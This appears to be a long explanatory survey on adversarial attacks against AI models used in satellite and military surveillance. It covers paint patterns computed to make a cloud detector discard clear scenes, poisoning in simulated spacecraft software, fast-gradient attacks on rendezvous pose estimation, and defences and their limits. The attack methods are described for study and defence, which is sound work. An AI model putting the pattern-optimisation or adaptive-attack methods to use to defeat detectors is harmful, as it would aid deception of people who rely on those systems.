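Most imaging satellites send everything they record to the ground, a practice that *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) calls a "bent pipe". But a satellite can collect pictures faster than it can send them, and clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment. If a satellite takes 900 pictures and discards the 600 cloudy ones, it needs only a third of the transmission time.

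PhiSat-1, a European demonstration satellite launched in September 2020, ran a neural network called CloudScout on board. According to *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026), the network was 92% accurate, took about a third of a second per image and used 1.8 watts.

Onboard processing can also speed up warnings, because the satellite can send a short alert before it sends the picture. *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (2026) describes tracking software for satellite video that sends a summary of a few hundred bytes for each sequence, less than one five-thousandth the size of a single uncompressed frame. The satellite sends the video clip only if the software has flagged it.

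PhiSat-1 was a civil project, but a military satellite that discarded pictures by the same rule would have the same weakness. An analyst could not go back to a deleted picture if another source later reported a launcher, whereas a picture processed on the ground can stay in an archive even if the detector missed the launcher in it.

Its absence may not look suspicious either. If a site has a two-thirds chance of cloud each day, and the days are independent, three cloudy days in a row have a 30% chance. As with image tiles that raise no alert on the ground, an operator could check a random sample, for instance by having the satellite send 1% of the pictures it would otherwise discard. If an attack hid the same base every day for 100 days, the chance of receiving at least one of those pictures would be:

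1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Over a single week, the chance would be only 7%.

### Making a clear scene count as cloudy

Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, studied how to make a satellite discard clear images. They built a copy of CloudScout from its published description and trained it on Sentinel-2 scenes, each about 10 kilometres across. The copy used three of Sentinel-2's 13 bands and labelled 95% of test scenes correctly.

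The researchers measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light at different wavelengths. They then had a computer choose a mixture of those paints for each square in a grid of 100 by 100. It used full knowledge of the detector to minimise:

total loss = cloud loss + α × paint penalty + β × camouflage penalty

The cloud loss falls as the detector becomes more confident that the scene is cloudy. The paint penalty falls as each colour gets closer to one of the 80 paints, and the camouflage penalty falls as the pattern gets closer to a chosen landscape in visible light. The weights α and β set the importance of each penalty.

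The computer pasted the pattern into 2,000 clear scenes at random positions and angles, with random changes in brightness. The table shows the results on 400 other scenes that the detector had labelled clear before the attack.

| Limits on the pattern | Scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 100% |
| Any colours | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to one of the paints | 19% |
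| Mixtures camouflaged as hills | 14% |
| Mixtures camouflaged as desert | 25% |
| Close to one of the paints and camouflaged as hills | 28% |
| Close to one of the paints and camouflaged as desert | 37% |

Under PhiSat-1's rule, even the most restricted pattern would have made the satellite discard 63% of the clear scenes. Camouflaging the pattern did not weaken the attack much because it had to match the landscape only in visible light. One of the detector's three bands is in the near infrared, where the pattern could look quite different from the landscape.

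A grid of 100 by 100 pixels covers four square kilometres at Sentinel-2's resolution. Du and colleagues point out that some airports and solar farms are larger than that. Splitting the pattern into four squares with the same total area made it much less effective. The detector still labelled 62% of scenes clear when the squares were close together and 87% when they were further apart.

A smaller pattern might work against a sharper camera, but it would hide less ground. At one metre per pixel, the same detector would cover a scene 512 metres across, and the pattern would be 100 metres wide. The satellite would then discard a picture of part of an airbase instead of the whole base.

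The team tested the attack only on image files, because it had no control over a satellite and couldn't afford to paint four square kilometres. The study also has no result for a plain white square, which the detector might classify as cloud even without a computed pattern. The camouflaged patterns make it less likely that whiteness explains the whole effect.

An opponent would have other problems outside the laboratory. Weather records could show that a base was clear on days when the satellite reported cloud, and a radar satellite would still detect the base. An air force could probably hide its aircraft in hangars for less than it would cost to paint four square kilometres.

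A detector that used all 13 bands resisted the attack much better and still labelled 96% of scenes clear. Paint has almost no effect in the band that water vapour blocks. Doubling the size of the detector helped much less. Under the same limits on the pattern, the original detector labelled 19% of scenes clear, a wider network 38%, and a deeper one 25%.

### Malicious code on board

The cloud-detector attack needs no access to the satellite. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, instead simulated an attacker who already has malicious code on board. They ran two attacks in NASA's Core Flight System, open-source software that real spacecraft use.

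The first targeted a navigation model trained on sensor data from a flight of New Shepard, a suborbital rocket. The malicious code raised the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the model's weights at each step, and retrained the model:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the best value of a weight is zero and the gradient is ten times the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves the weight, so it approaches zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies it by −4, and after ten steps it is about a million times its starting value.

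In the simulation, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.9 increased the model's mean squared error from close to zero to about 8.8 × 10²⁵. The study calls this attack poisoning, although it changed a training setting rather than the data. An error that large would be easy to catch, because a simple check could reject physically impossible predictions. A subtler change would be more dangerous, but the study didn't test one.

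The second attack used video from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. The code added random noise to each frame before it reached a crater-detection model, which then failed to identify the craters. The study gives no error rates. The test shows that noisy images can make a crater detector fail, but because the noise was random, it doesn't show how well changes computed to fool the model would work. Thummala and colleagues suggest that mission operators might not notice such changes.

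Both simulations start with the code already on board, though getting it there is the hardest step. The researchers expect an attacker with that much access to prefer blunt methods, such as deleting the model.

One possible route is a component from an outside supplier. In *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026), a malicious component forged readings from a sensor that measures a satellite's orientation, and the ground software accepted them. This was also a simulation and involved no AI model, but it shows why suppliers matter, since buyers often can't inspect a component's code before launch and can hardly replace it afterwards.

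### Misleading a spacecraft during a rendezvous

A spacecraft that approaches another to inspect, refuel or capture it has to know the other craft's position and orientation, together called its pose. A neural network can estimate the pose from camera images. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on computer-generated pictures of the satellite Jason-1. Without an attack, its average errors were 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation.

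They then simulated an approach from 60 metres to 10 metres away. The attack used the fast gradient sign method, with full knowledge of the network. It altered 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive frames, starting at one of six distances, which gave 24 combinations for each attack strength. The attack succeeded if the spacecraft missed its final position by more than a metre.

| Change to each pixel, as a share of the brightness range | All successful attacks | Successful attacks on 15 or 20 frames that began within 30 metres |
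|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| 30% | 13 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| 10% | 2 of 24 | 1 of 6 |
| 5% | 10 of 24 | 6 of 6 |

Long attacks near the end of the approach usually worked, probably because the guidance software had little time to correct course afterwards. The result for a 10% change is odd, since a 5% change worked five times as often. The study gives only one outcome for each combination, so chance may have played a part. Missing the final position doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

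To detect the attack, Wang and colleagues calculated how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed to each of the network's nine outputs. They trained a second network to distinguish contributions under attack from normal ones. It classified 99.21% of frames correctly in simulated approaches. On laboratory photographs of a one-ninth scale model, its accuracy averaged 96.29% overall and 90.44% for the weakest attack.

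These figures combine missed attacks with false alarms. The laboratory camera took 30 frames per second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean a false alarm about every three seconds. The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same type of attack, at the same strengths. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that mislead the pose network without disturbing those contributions much.

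The detector only raises an alarm, and the researchers did not settle how the spacecraft should then recover the correct pose. The spacecraft could stop or back away, but an opponent who only wanted to prevent an inspection would then succeed.

The attack also altered image files, so a real attacker would need access to the camera's data. A satellite's owner might instead paint a pattern on the satellite. At 10 metres, the pattern would cover far more pixels than a patch on a car seen from orbit. This is conjecture, because the study didn't test a physical pattern.

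### Ranking the risks

Shigol, Peled and colleagues tried to rank such threats in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a paper presented at a workshop in February 2026. They scored attacks by how feasible they are, how often similar attacks have worked in published research and how much harm they could do. A form of poisoning came first with an average score of 8.42, and a form of evasion scored 7.99.

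The ranking says little about surveillance or targeting, because none of the five cases it scores involves analysing images or tracking objects:

- avoiding jamming in a network of satellites in low orbit
- steering the radio beams of a geostationary satellite
- allocating radio frequencies on board
- detecting interference from a ground centre
- detecting faults in a satellite's own equipment.

The order also isn't the same in every case. For detecting faults, evasion scored slightly higher than poisoning, at 6.80 to 6.73.

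The scores depend partly on weights for how easily an attacker can reach a model. The weight is 1.0 for users' equipment, 0.7 for ground systems, 0.4 for a satellite's payload (its cameras and other mission equipment) and 0.1 for the systems that run the satellite itself. Government satellites get 0.2, while those of private and research operators get 0.8. Shigol and colleagues describe these values as heuristics, not measured probabilities. Poisoning still ranked highest when they tried other weights, but their examples vary only the weights for different orbits.

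A single weight for the payload also fits imaging satellites poorly. An attacker has to break into the satellite or its supply chain to alter CloudScout's code, but an evasion attack only requires painting a field and waiting for the satellite to pass. If the assessment had included a cloud detector, evasion might have ranked higher.

### Access, computing and repair

| | On the ground | On the satellite |
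|---|---|---|
| Ways to reach the model | Networks, staff and suppliers | Suppliers before launch, or the ground station's link afterwards |
| Ways to alter the scene | Patterns, decoys and weather | The same |
| Computing | Large models, and several can check one picture | Small models with limited power |
| Repair | Install a new model directly | Send it over a link that may be slow and brief |
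| Evidence after a failure | The original picture, if archived | Perhaps only a summary |

A model that runs on a satellite can still be attacked from the ground. Developers usually train the model on Earth and load it before launch, so an attacker could corrupt it there without contacting the satellite. Later updates pass through a ground station, which an intruder could use to replace a sound model with a corrupted one.

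The speed of that link limits how quickly an operator can repair a model. On one satellite measured in *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (2026), sending a 528-megabyte model would take about 5.9 minutes, but *SateLight* (2025) gives a typical rate of only tens to hundreds of kilobits per second. At 100 kilobits per second, the same model would take almost 12 hours to send, or about 70 ten-minute passes.

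PhiSat-1's designers therefore limited its model to 5 megabytes, which would take less than seven minutes to send at that rate. Du, Doan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* that such a small model may be less accurate and easier to attack. The cloud-detector test only weakly supports the claim that small models are easier to attack, because the extra bands helped much more than the extra size.

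Operators can also send only the parts of a model that have changed. The 2023 study adapted a 94-megabyte network to a new sensor by changing as little as 1% of its weights. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) reports a successful software update on BUPT-2, a working satellite, but notes that the slowest links can't carry even partial updates to gigabyte-sized models.

The survey *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) recommends introducing updates in stages and being able to return to the previous version. This would limit the damage from a faulty or malicious update, but it would also delay a repair across a large group of satellites.

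Even with a faster link, developers would need correctly labeled pictures of a pattern to correct a model it has fooled. If the satellite has discarded those pictures as cloudy, the developers have nothing to label until they change its rule for discarding images or photograph the site with another satellite.

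## Which defences work, and against what?

No published defence stops every attack on a surveillance model. Extra training on altered pictures can make a detector much harder to fool with a patch on a car roof, and a digital signature exposes changes made to a picture in transit. But a signature doesn't help against a physical patch, because the picture of the patch is genuine. Many defences also look better in tests than they should, because the simulated attacker doesn't know about them.

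| Defence | Attack it answers | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered pictures | Patches and pixel changes similar to those in the training | Some accuracy on ordinary pictures | Unfamiliar attacks |
| Detecting manipulated pictures | Fake or edited image files | False alarms | Subtle pixel changes and new methods |
| Certified limits | Any change below a proven size | Often thousands of model runs per picture | Larger changes |
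| Signatures and records of origin | Tampering after the source has signed the data | Secure keys and shared formats | Patterns on the ground and false data from the source |
| Comparing sensors, times and physical laws | Attacks that mislead only one source | More sensors and slower answers | Deceptions that fit all the evidence |

### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training means attacking a model while training it. For each training picture, a computer searches for the small change r that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered picture:

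minimise over θ the average of: max J(x + r, y, θ), subject to |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If each search takes ten steps, training takes about 11 times as long.

The simple model with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 shows why adversarial training can work and why it reduces accuracy. Changing every pixel by 0.01 lowered the model's score by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5. Suppose adversarial training makes the model ignore all but the 1,000 most reliable pixels. The same attack now lowers the score by only 0.1. But the model no longer uses many faint clues, so it is less confident on ordinary pictures, and an unaltered picture of an aircraft might score 0.3 instead of 0.5. The attack would lower that score to 0.2, which is still positive, so the model's answer would not change.

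Adversarial training has lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 20%, according to earlier work that Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite in *ARMOR*. When they tried the method on a car detector with fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures, the training was unstable and the results were poor.

They therefore developed a method that needs less computation. During training, they pasted a patch of random noise on every car and blacked out everything outside the rectangles marking the cars. Blacking out the background alone taught the detector to treat anything that wasn't black as a car. Adding the original pictures back in the last phase of training largely removed the resulting false alarms.

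The team tested the method on the Adelaide street video from the earlier experiment with printed patches, using 780 frames for training and the other 63 for testing. The table shows the detector's average confidence in the cars.

| Detector | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed on the detector under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Retrained on the street in the ordinary way | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
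| Retrained with ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

ARMOR also helped against printed patches on real cars, where average confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR and 0.38 with ordinary retraining. However, the attacker who made these patches didn't know about the defence. ARMOR had a larger drawback under motion blur. In blurred footage of cars without patches, its confidence dropped to 0.65, while the ordinary detector's was 0.95.

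Comparing confidence scores also exaggerates ARMOR's advantage. Under the strongest attack in the table, the ordinary retrained detector still had an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. The attacked cars scored low, but higher than almost everything else in the street, so a defender could have found most of them by lowering the detection threshold. That would probably work less well on a crowded airbase, where fuel trucks and other equipment would also pass a lower threshold.

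Retraining can help with radar too. For a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues added simulated corner reflectors to vehicles in radar images. The detector's average precision across ten vehicle types fell from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. But they always placed the reflector at the centre of the vehicle, so the result doesn't show how well the retrained model would detect vehicles with several reflectors in computed positions.

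*Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning-Based Overhead Imaging* (Braun, Reisman and colleagues, 2022) compared three defences. One checked the model's answers against outside evidence about activity in the area, and another looked for abnormal values inside the model. The third, which used techniques inspired by biology, worked best. It improved resistance to attacks by up to 34.6% over traditional augmentation (training on varied copies of each picture) and by up to 80.4% over a model without any such defence.

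These are the largest gains, not averages, and they measure improvement rather than the accuracy that remained under attack. If a model were right 50% of the time under attack, a 34.6% improvement would raise that to about 67% if the figure is relative, or about 85% if it is in percentage points.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In adaptive testing, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Suppose a defender runs each picture through a filter g before the detector sees it. A test that isn't adaptive uses a change r computed on the detector alone. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the calculation:

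maximise J(g(x + r), y, θ)

If g is JPEG compression, the calculation favours smooth patterns, which survive compression better than fine-grained noise. Printed patches are usually smooth already, so in the street test a JPEG-based defence raised confidence under the transferred patch only from 0.36 to 0.42. Wang and colleagues note that attackers who knew JPEG compression was in use had already defeated it.

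A defence can also make an attack fail by hiding the gradient. A detector converts its raw score into a confidence with the logistic function, which is almost flat at high scores. At a score of 10, the confidence is 99.995% and its slope is only about 0.000045. An attacker who follows the gradient of the confidence gets almost no guidance, so the detector seems robust, but the attacker can lower the raw score directly instead.

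Such mistakes were once common. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers, and their adaptive attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh.

ARMOR did better, but its result also depended on the attack. When the team varied the attack in five ways, the detector's average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The most effective version started from a random pattern instead of the patch computed on the original detector, and it pushed the average just below the usual threshold of 0.50. The 0.62 in the table therefore overstates the protection. Adaptive tests can reveal a weakness in a defence, but they can't rule out a stronger attack.

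The comparison with other defences was not fully adaptive either. The team tested JPEG compression and the other add-on defences with patches computed on the retrained detector without the add-on. Patches computed with the add-on in place might have done more damage.

Nobody has reported an attack designed to evade the spacecraft-camera attack detector or the detector of known patches. The light-curve filters failed even against attacks computed on a substitute model. *IPG* (2025) used a better test. It retrained a detector on computed patches and then attacked it again.

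Secrecy offers limited protection, even if a real opponent knows much less than an adaptive attacker. The RAND team attacked a simple classifier that normally identified everyday photographs with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier lowered its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still lowered it to 18%.

The team also tried keeping spare models in reserve, in case an opponent stole the one in use. The models had to split the training data, so each of the three learned from only a third of it. The attack that left the full model with 18% accuracy left these with only 10% to 12%. Secretly scrambling the pixels made attacks much less effective, but it lowered the model's accuracy without an attack by 20%.

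### Detecting manipulated pictures

A defender can train a second model to recognise altered pictures and send them to an analyst. This adds little delay, and the original detector doesn't need to change.

The broadest test on overhead images is *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. Zaveri and Maiya tested 20 model designs, including ordinary vision models, models already trained on satellite data and vision-language models. The models had to tell authentic images from three kinds of manipulation: content made by generative AI, small changes to pixels, and adversarial patches.

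The models' main difficulty was telling authentic images from those with subtle pixel changes. They generally recognised AI-generated content and patches more easily, at least when the test images resembled the training images. Analysts can't see subtle pixel changes either, so they have little chance of correcting the models' mistakes.

The models also did worse on unseen variants of the manipulations and on images from outside collections. An opponent would probably use both. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a model that does well on a benchmark won't necessarily screen images reliably in practice.

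*Deepfake Geography* (2025) reports that a vision transformer distinguished real from AI-generated satellite images with 95.11% accuracy. The study used equal numbers of each, but fakes should be rare in a military feed. If 100 of 100,000 images were fake and a model classified 95% of each kind correctly, fewer than 2% of the images it flagged would be fake. Analysts could check only images that might lead to a strike, but they would then miss fakes elsewhere.

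Detectors have had better results on ordinary camera images. *AEGIS* describes a system that ranked attacked images above unattacked ones 96.1% of the time for the fast gradient sign method and 94.2% for projected gradient descent. For patches, its precision was 93.4% and its recall was 89.6%. These figures may not hold for satellite images, where objects are smaller and haze can blur the traces of an attack.

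Test data for detecting manipulated satellite images are still scarce. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype collection of 30 manipulated and 30 authentic images. Each comes with a mask marking any altered pixels, so researchers can also test whether software locates the alteration. But with only 30 manipulated images, a detector that caught 27 could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 73% to 98%. *GDD* (2026) introduces another collection and notes that researchers had yet to test recent methods from other fields systematically on overhead images.

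A detector that looks for altered image files also can't catch physical deception. If an opponent parks a dummy aircraft on a runway, the image file showing it is unaltered.

### Limits that a defender can prove

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the model's answer. The guarantee holds for every method of making such changes, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

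Randomised smoothing is a well-known example. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a cautious estimate of that label's share of the votes. No change smaller than R can then alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. If σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

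That is a small allowance. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a change of this size:

√10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even the faint attack from the earlier example. A six-metre patch that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 is much further outside it:

√400 × 0.5 = 10

More noise would extend the guarantee, but this much noise already changes a typical pixel by about a quarter of the brightness range, which could hide a small vehicle.

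Smoothing is also slow. Running the model on 1,000 noisy copies of each tile would take 1.1 million runs for the 1,100-tile airbase image, instead of 1,100. In the Adelaide street test, smoothing gave an average confidence of 0.91 for cars without patches but only 0.46 for cars with patches of random noise.

Other certified defences protect against adversarial patches. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) assumes that the attacker knows the model and can change one square of limited size anywhere in the picture. The defence covers one part of the picture after another and runs the model each time. At least one cover hides the whole patch, so disagreement between the answers can reveal the attack.

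Suppose the patch is at most 20 pixels wide. A cover 30 pixels wide, moved ten pixels at a time, will always hide it completely in at least one position. On a tile of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, this takes 98 positions in each direction:

98 × 98 = 9,604 model runs

A cover large enough to hide the patch may also hide much of the aircraft under it. If the opponent places two patches far apart, no single cover hides both, so the guarantee no longer applies. Wang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker, one of the few certified defences for detectors, also fails against large or multiple patches.

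Even when a guarantee applies, it ensures only that the model's answer won't change, not that it is correct. If the model mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher in the original image, the guarantee can still cover that wrong answer.

### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature can stop pixel-level attacks on the data link, provided the attacker doesn't have the secret key. The satellite's software calculates a short number, called a hash, from the image file and signs it with the key. If someone then changes even one pixel, the file no longer matches the signed hash, and the receiver's check fails. Signing and checking take a fraction of a second and don't affect the detector's accuracy.

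But the ground computers change the picture when they correct it for terrain and cut it into tiles, so each step has to check the old signature and add a new one. This maintains the picture's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. An intruder who controls one of the steps could still alter the picture and have the software sign the result.

Provenance can also limit the damage from poisoned training data. In the earlier example, a dishonest contractor altered 100 of 10,000 pictures. If the developer has a record of who labelled each picture, she can discard all of that contractor's work and retrain the model. Without the record, she may have to check all 10,000 pictures again. But the record doesn't identify the dishonest contractor, so someone has to discover the problem first.

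Orbital data often lack such records. Schultz, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Data Insights, Pedigree, and Automation for Space Domain Awareness*, report that operators often email satellite positions or post them in chat rooms. Staff sometimes retype the numbers when two systems aren't connected. A TLE doesn't list the sensors that supplied its data, and publishers often omit its creation time.

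The researchers, who all work for the defence company Lockheed Martin, would like orbital data to come with details of the observations behind it. The existing Orbit Comprehensive Message format can include the number of observations, the time since the last one, and the names and types of the sensors. With these details, an operator could give more weight to an orbit based on both radar and telescope data, which is harder to falsify than one based on a single source.

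They also found no standard way to recall a bad record. A publisher can delete or replace it, but a user who has already downloaded it may never find out. A recall system would help with forgeries and honest mistakes, but it would require suppliers to reveal more about their sensors, which some consider a trade secret or a security risk. Many military systems still depend on TLEs, so the extra information won't reach everyone soon.

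### Comparing sensors, times and physical laws

The last defence is to check whether a result agrees with other evidence. In the RAND report's scenario, a military looks for a valuable object with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, so a printed patch could mislead only the cameras.

The team warns against settling disagreements between systems by simple majority vote, because two can fail at once. Its example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

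The team recommends that software keep a continuous record of each object even when its label changes. If a radar model labels an object "launcher" on Monday and a camera model labels the same spot "truck" on Tuesday, the software should keep the first result, treat the two as one object with a disputed identity, and alert an analyst.

Repeated pictures also give a detector more chances to find a target. The RAND team calculated that if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes about 30 frames per second and evenly spread failures, but a patch that works in one frame will probably also work in the next. At the same failure rate, a satellite that takes one picture a day would detect the vehicle once every 100 days. An attacker can also prepare for repeated pictures, as Czaja and colleagues did when they computed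 squares to work on a sequence of pictures.

A patch's effect also depends on its size in the picture, so a defender can run the detector on several enlarged and reduced copies of each picture. The RAND team reported that in its desert flights, patches could make a detector split the Jeep into two objects at about 100 feet, but the effect disappeared higher up. Running the detector on three copies would take roughly three times as much computing, and an attacker who knew the copies' sizes could try to design a pattern that works at all of them.

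Physical laws provide another check. On flat ground, the length of a shadow is:

shadow = height / tan(angle of the Sun above the horizon)

Software could detect an aircraft pasted into an image by measuring its shadow, though a careful forger would correct the shadow. If the Sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, an aircraft tail 12 metres high casts a shadow about 14 metres long. If the aircraft was copied from a picture taken with the Sun at 55 degrees, the tail's shadow will be only about 8 metres long. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the difference is about 20 pixels.

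Orbits are harder to fake in some ways. Tilting a circular orbit by an angle i requires a change of speed of:

Δv = 2 × v × sin(i/2)

Tilting a satellite's orbit by ten degrees requires a velocity change of about 1.3 kilometres per second if the satellite is in low orbit, moving at 7.5 kilometres per second. Most satellites don't have enough fuel for that, so a new record that shows such a change overnight is probably forged or belongs to another satellite.

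A forged record passes this check if its error is small enough to look like the result of an ordinary manoeuvre. A burn of 4 centimetres per second, for example, shifts a satellite's position along its orbit by about 10 kilometres in a day. Schultz and colleagues note that a single new TLE isn't enough to distinguish a real manoeuvre from a faulty record, so analysts have to wait for more data.

### Government testing programmes

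Governments also fund their own tests. Armory, a software testbed, grew out of GARD, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2019. One of its scenarios simulates an attack on a model that sorts overhead images into 45 kinds of scene, with 700 images of each. The scenario assumes that a human operator monitors the system only passively or not at all. It lets research teams compare defences on the same test, but it dates from 2020 and doesn't involve finding individual aircraft or vehicles.

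Two later US programmes are closer to military use. In 2024, the NGA announced a pilot programme that uses a standard evaluation method to accredit AI models that analyse imagery. In 2025, DARPA began seeking teams for SABER, a programme to build an AI red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses). SABER covers battlefield AI and combines attacks on models with physical, cyber and electronic attacks.

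Accreditation against a standard evaluation lets a buyer compare models, but a developer can tune a model to pass a known test. A red team can instead adapt its attack to each system, though the results depend on the team's skill and how much time it has. Results from either method may become outdated when the developer retrains the model, because the new version can have different weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon also set up support teams to respond quickly when an opponent attacks an AI system. They estimate that developing a fix would take days to weeks, installing new software would take hours, and retraining staff would take weeks. They give no fixed estimate of how long noticing the attack would take, which would depend on luck, statistical alerts and how often someone checks the model's output.

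## Have such attacks been used, and how do they compare with decoys and jamming?

No military has been publicly confirmed to have used a computed adversarial attack, meaning one calculated with the help of a model, against another's surveillance system. Armies at war have used cheaper tricks. Russia has laid tyres on bombers and painted stripes on trucks, and Iran has set out dummy missile launchers. RAND argued in 2022 that cheaper methods often make more sense than computed patterns. Its argument is convincing for vehicles that move but less so for large fixed sites, and it doesn't cover decoys or hacked image feeds.

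### Why silence proves little

Both attackers and defenders have reasons to keep such attacks secret. If an attacker reveals an adversarial pattern, the defender can retrain its model on it. The defender may never notice the attack, and one that does will not want to reveal the weakness.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a military has used a computed attack, and a 10% chance that such a use would become public. If no report appears, the first figure should fall only to:

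(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

If 80% of uses became public, the same silence would lower it to 17%.

How much can be inferred from the lack of reported attacks depends on the kind of attack. Commercial satellites often photograph airfields, and outsiders spotted Russia's tyres and painted jets in such pictures. A bold computed patch several metres wide would look at least as strange, so the lack of sightings is some evidence that such patches have not been used. The same reasoning does not apply to changes to an image file or a training set, which leave nothing on the ground to photograph.

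### Tyres, stripes and painted jets

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres on their wings and fuselages. The US defence news site TWZ suggested in *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* that the tyres might confuse cruise missiles that match camera images to find their targets, but said nobody knew how well this worked. Image matching doesn't require machine learning, so the tyres may not have been meant to fool AI.

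A year later, TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that a senior US military technologist had confirmed why the tyres were there. She was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she made a weaker claim, giving tyres on wings as an example of a change that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. She did not name Russia in that passage or claim that the tyres had saved a bomber. Her colleague Michael Foster did mention Russia, in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, but said only that the tyres were "presumably" there to defeat AI.

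If Russia did mean the tyres to mislead a machine-learning model, they were an adversarial attack in the broad sense, but there is no public evidence that anyone computed where to put them.

Russia has also repainted warships, which is the case closest to space surveillance. According to Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine*, the paint probably wouldn't fool an experienced analyst with time to study a satellite picture. The paint could still slow down analysts accounting for a whole fleet, and it might affect software that identifies ships by length and shape.

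Russia has painted fake fighter jets on its airfields. Justin Bronk of the London think tank RUSI thought they were probably meant to lure Ukrainian attack drones that use simple image recognition away from real aircraft (RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*).

Striped Russian trucks appeared on social media in mid-2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls that extend even to the wheels. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Lab, 2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that a model may not recognise zebra-striped trucks because they are unlikely to appear in its training data.

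The stripes make a truck much easier for a person to see, and Newdick points out that Ukraine could train its drones to hunt for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms. Thermal cameras would still detect the engine's heat.

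Ukraine's defence innovation platform Brave1 says a human always authorises drone strikes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. If so, the stripes could help mainly before authorisation, if the software misses the truck and the operator never looks at it. Measuring the effect would require comparing the losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and neither side has published such figures.

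### Decoys in the Iran war

Iran used decoys, a more traditional method. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* relays a New York Times report of 3 April 2026 that Iran had deployed significant numbers of them, including dummy missile launchers. Analysts could not tell how many of the launchers that American and Israeli forces had hit were real.

If strikes destroyed 100 apparent launchers, of which between 20 and 60 were dummies, Iran would have lost between 40 and 80 real ones. If it had started with 150, it would still have between 70 and 110. The decoys would have used up weapons and, even after being destroyed, would leave the attacker unsure how many launchers remain.

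Besides using decoys, Iran protected its launchers by dispersing them and moving them between sites, according to Western military intelligence assessments described in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. The public accounts don't show how many launchers survived because of decoys and how many because they had moved.

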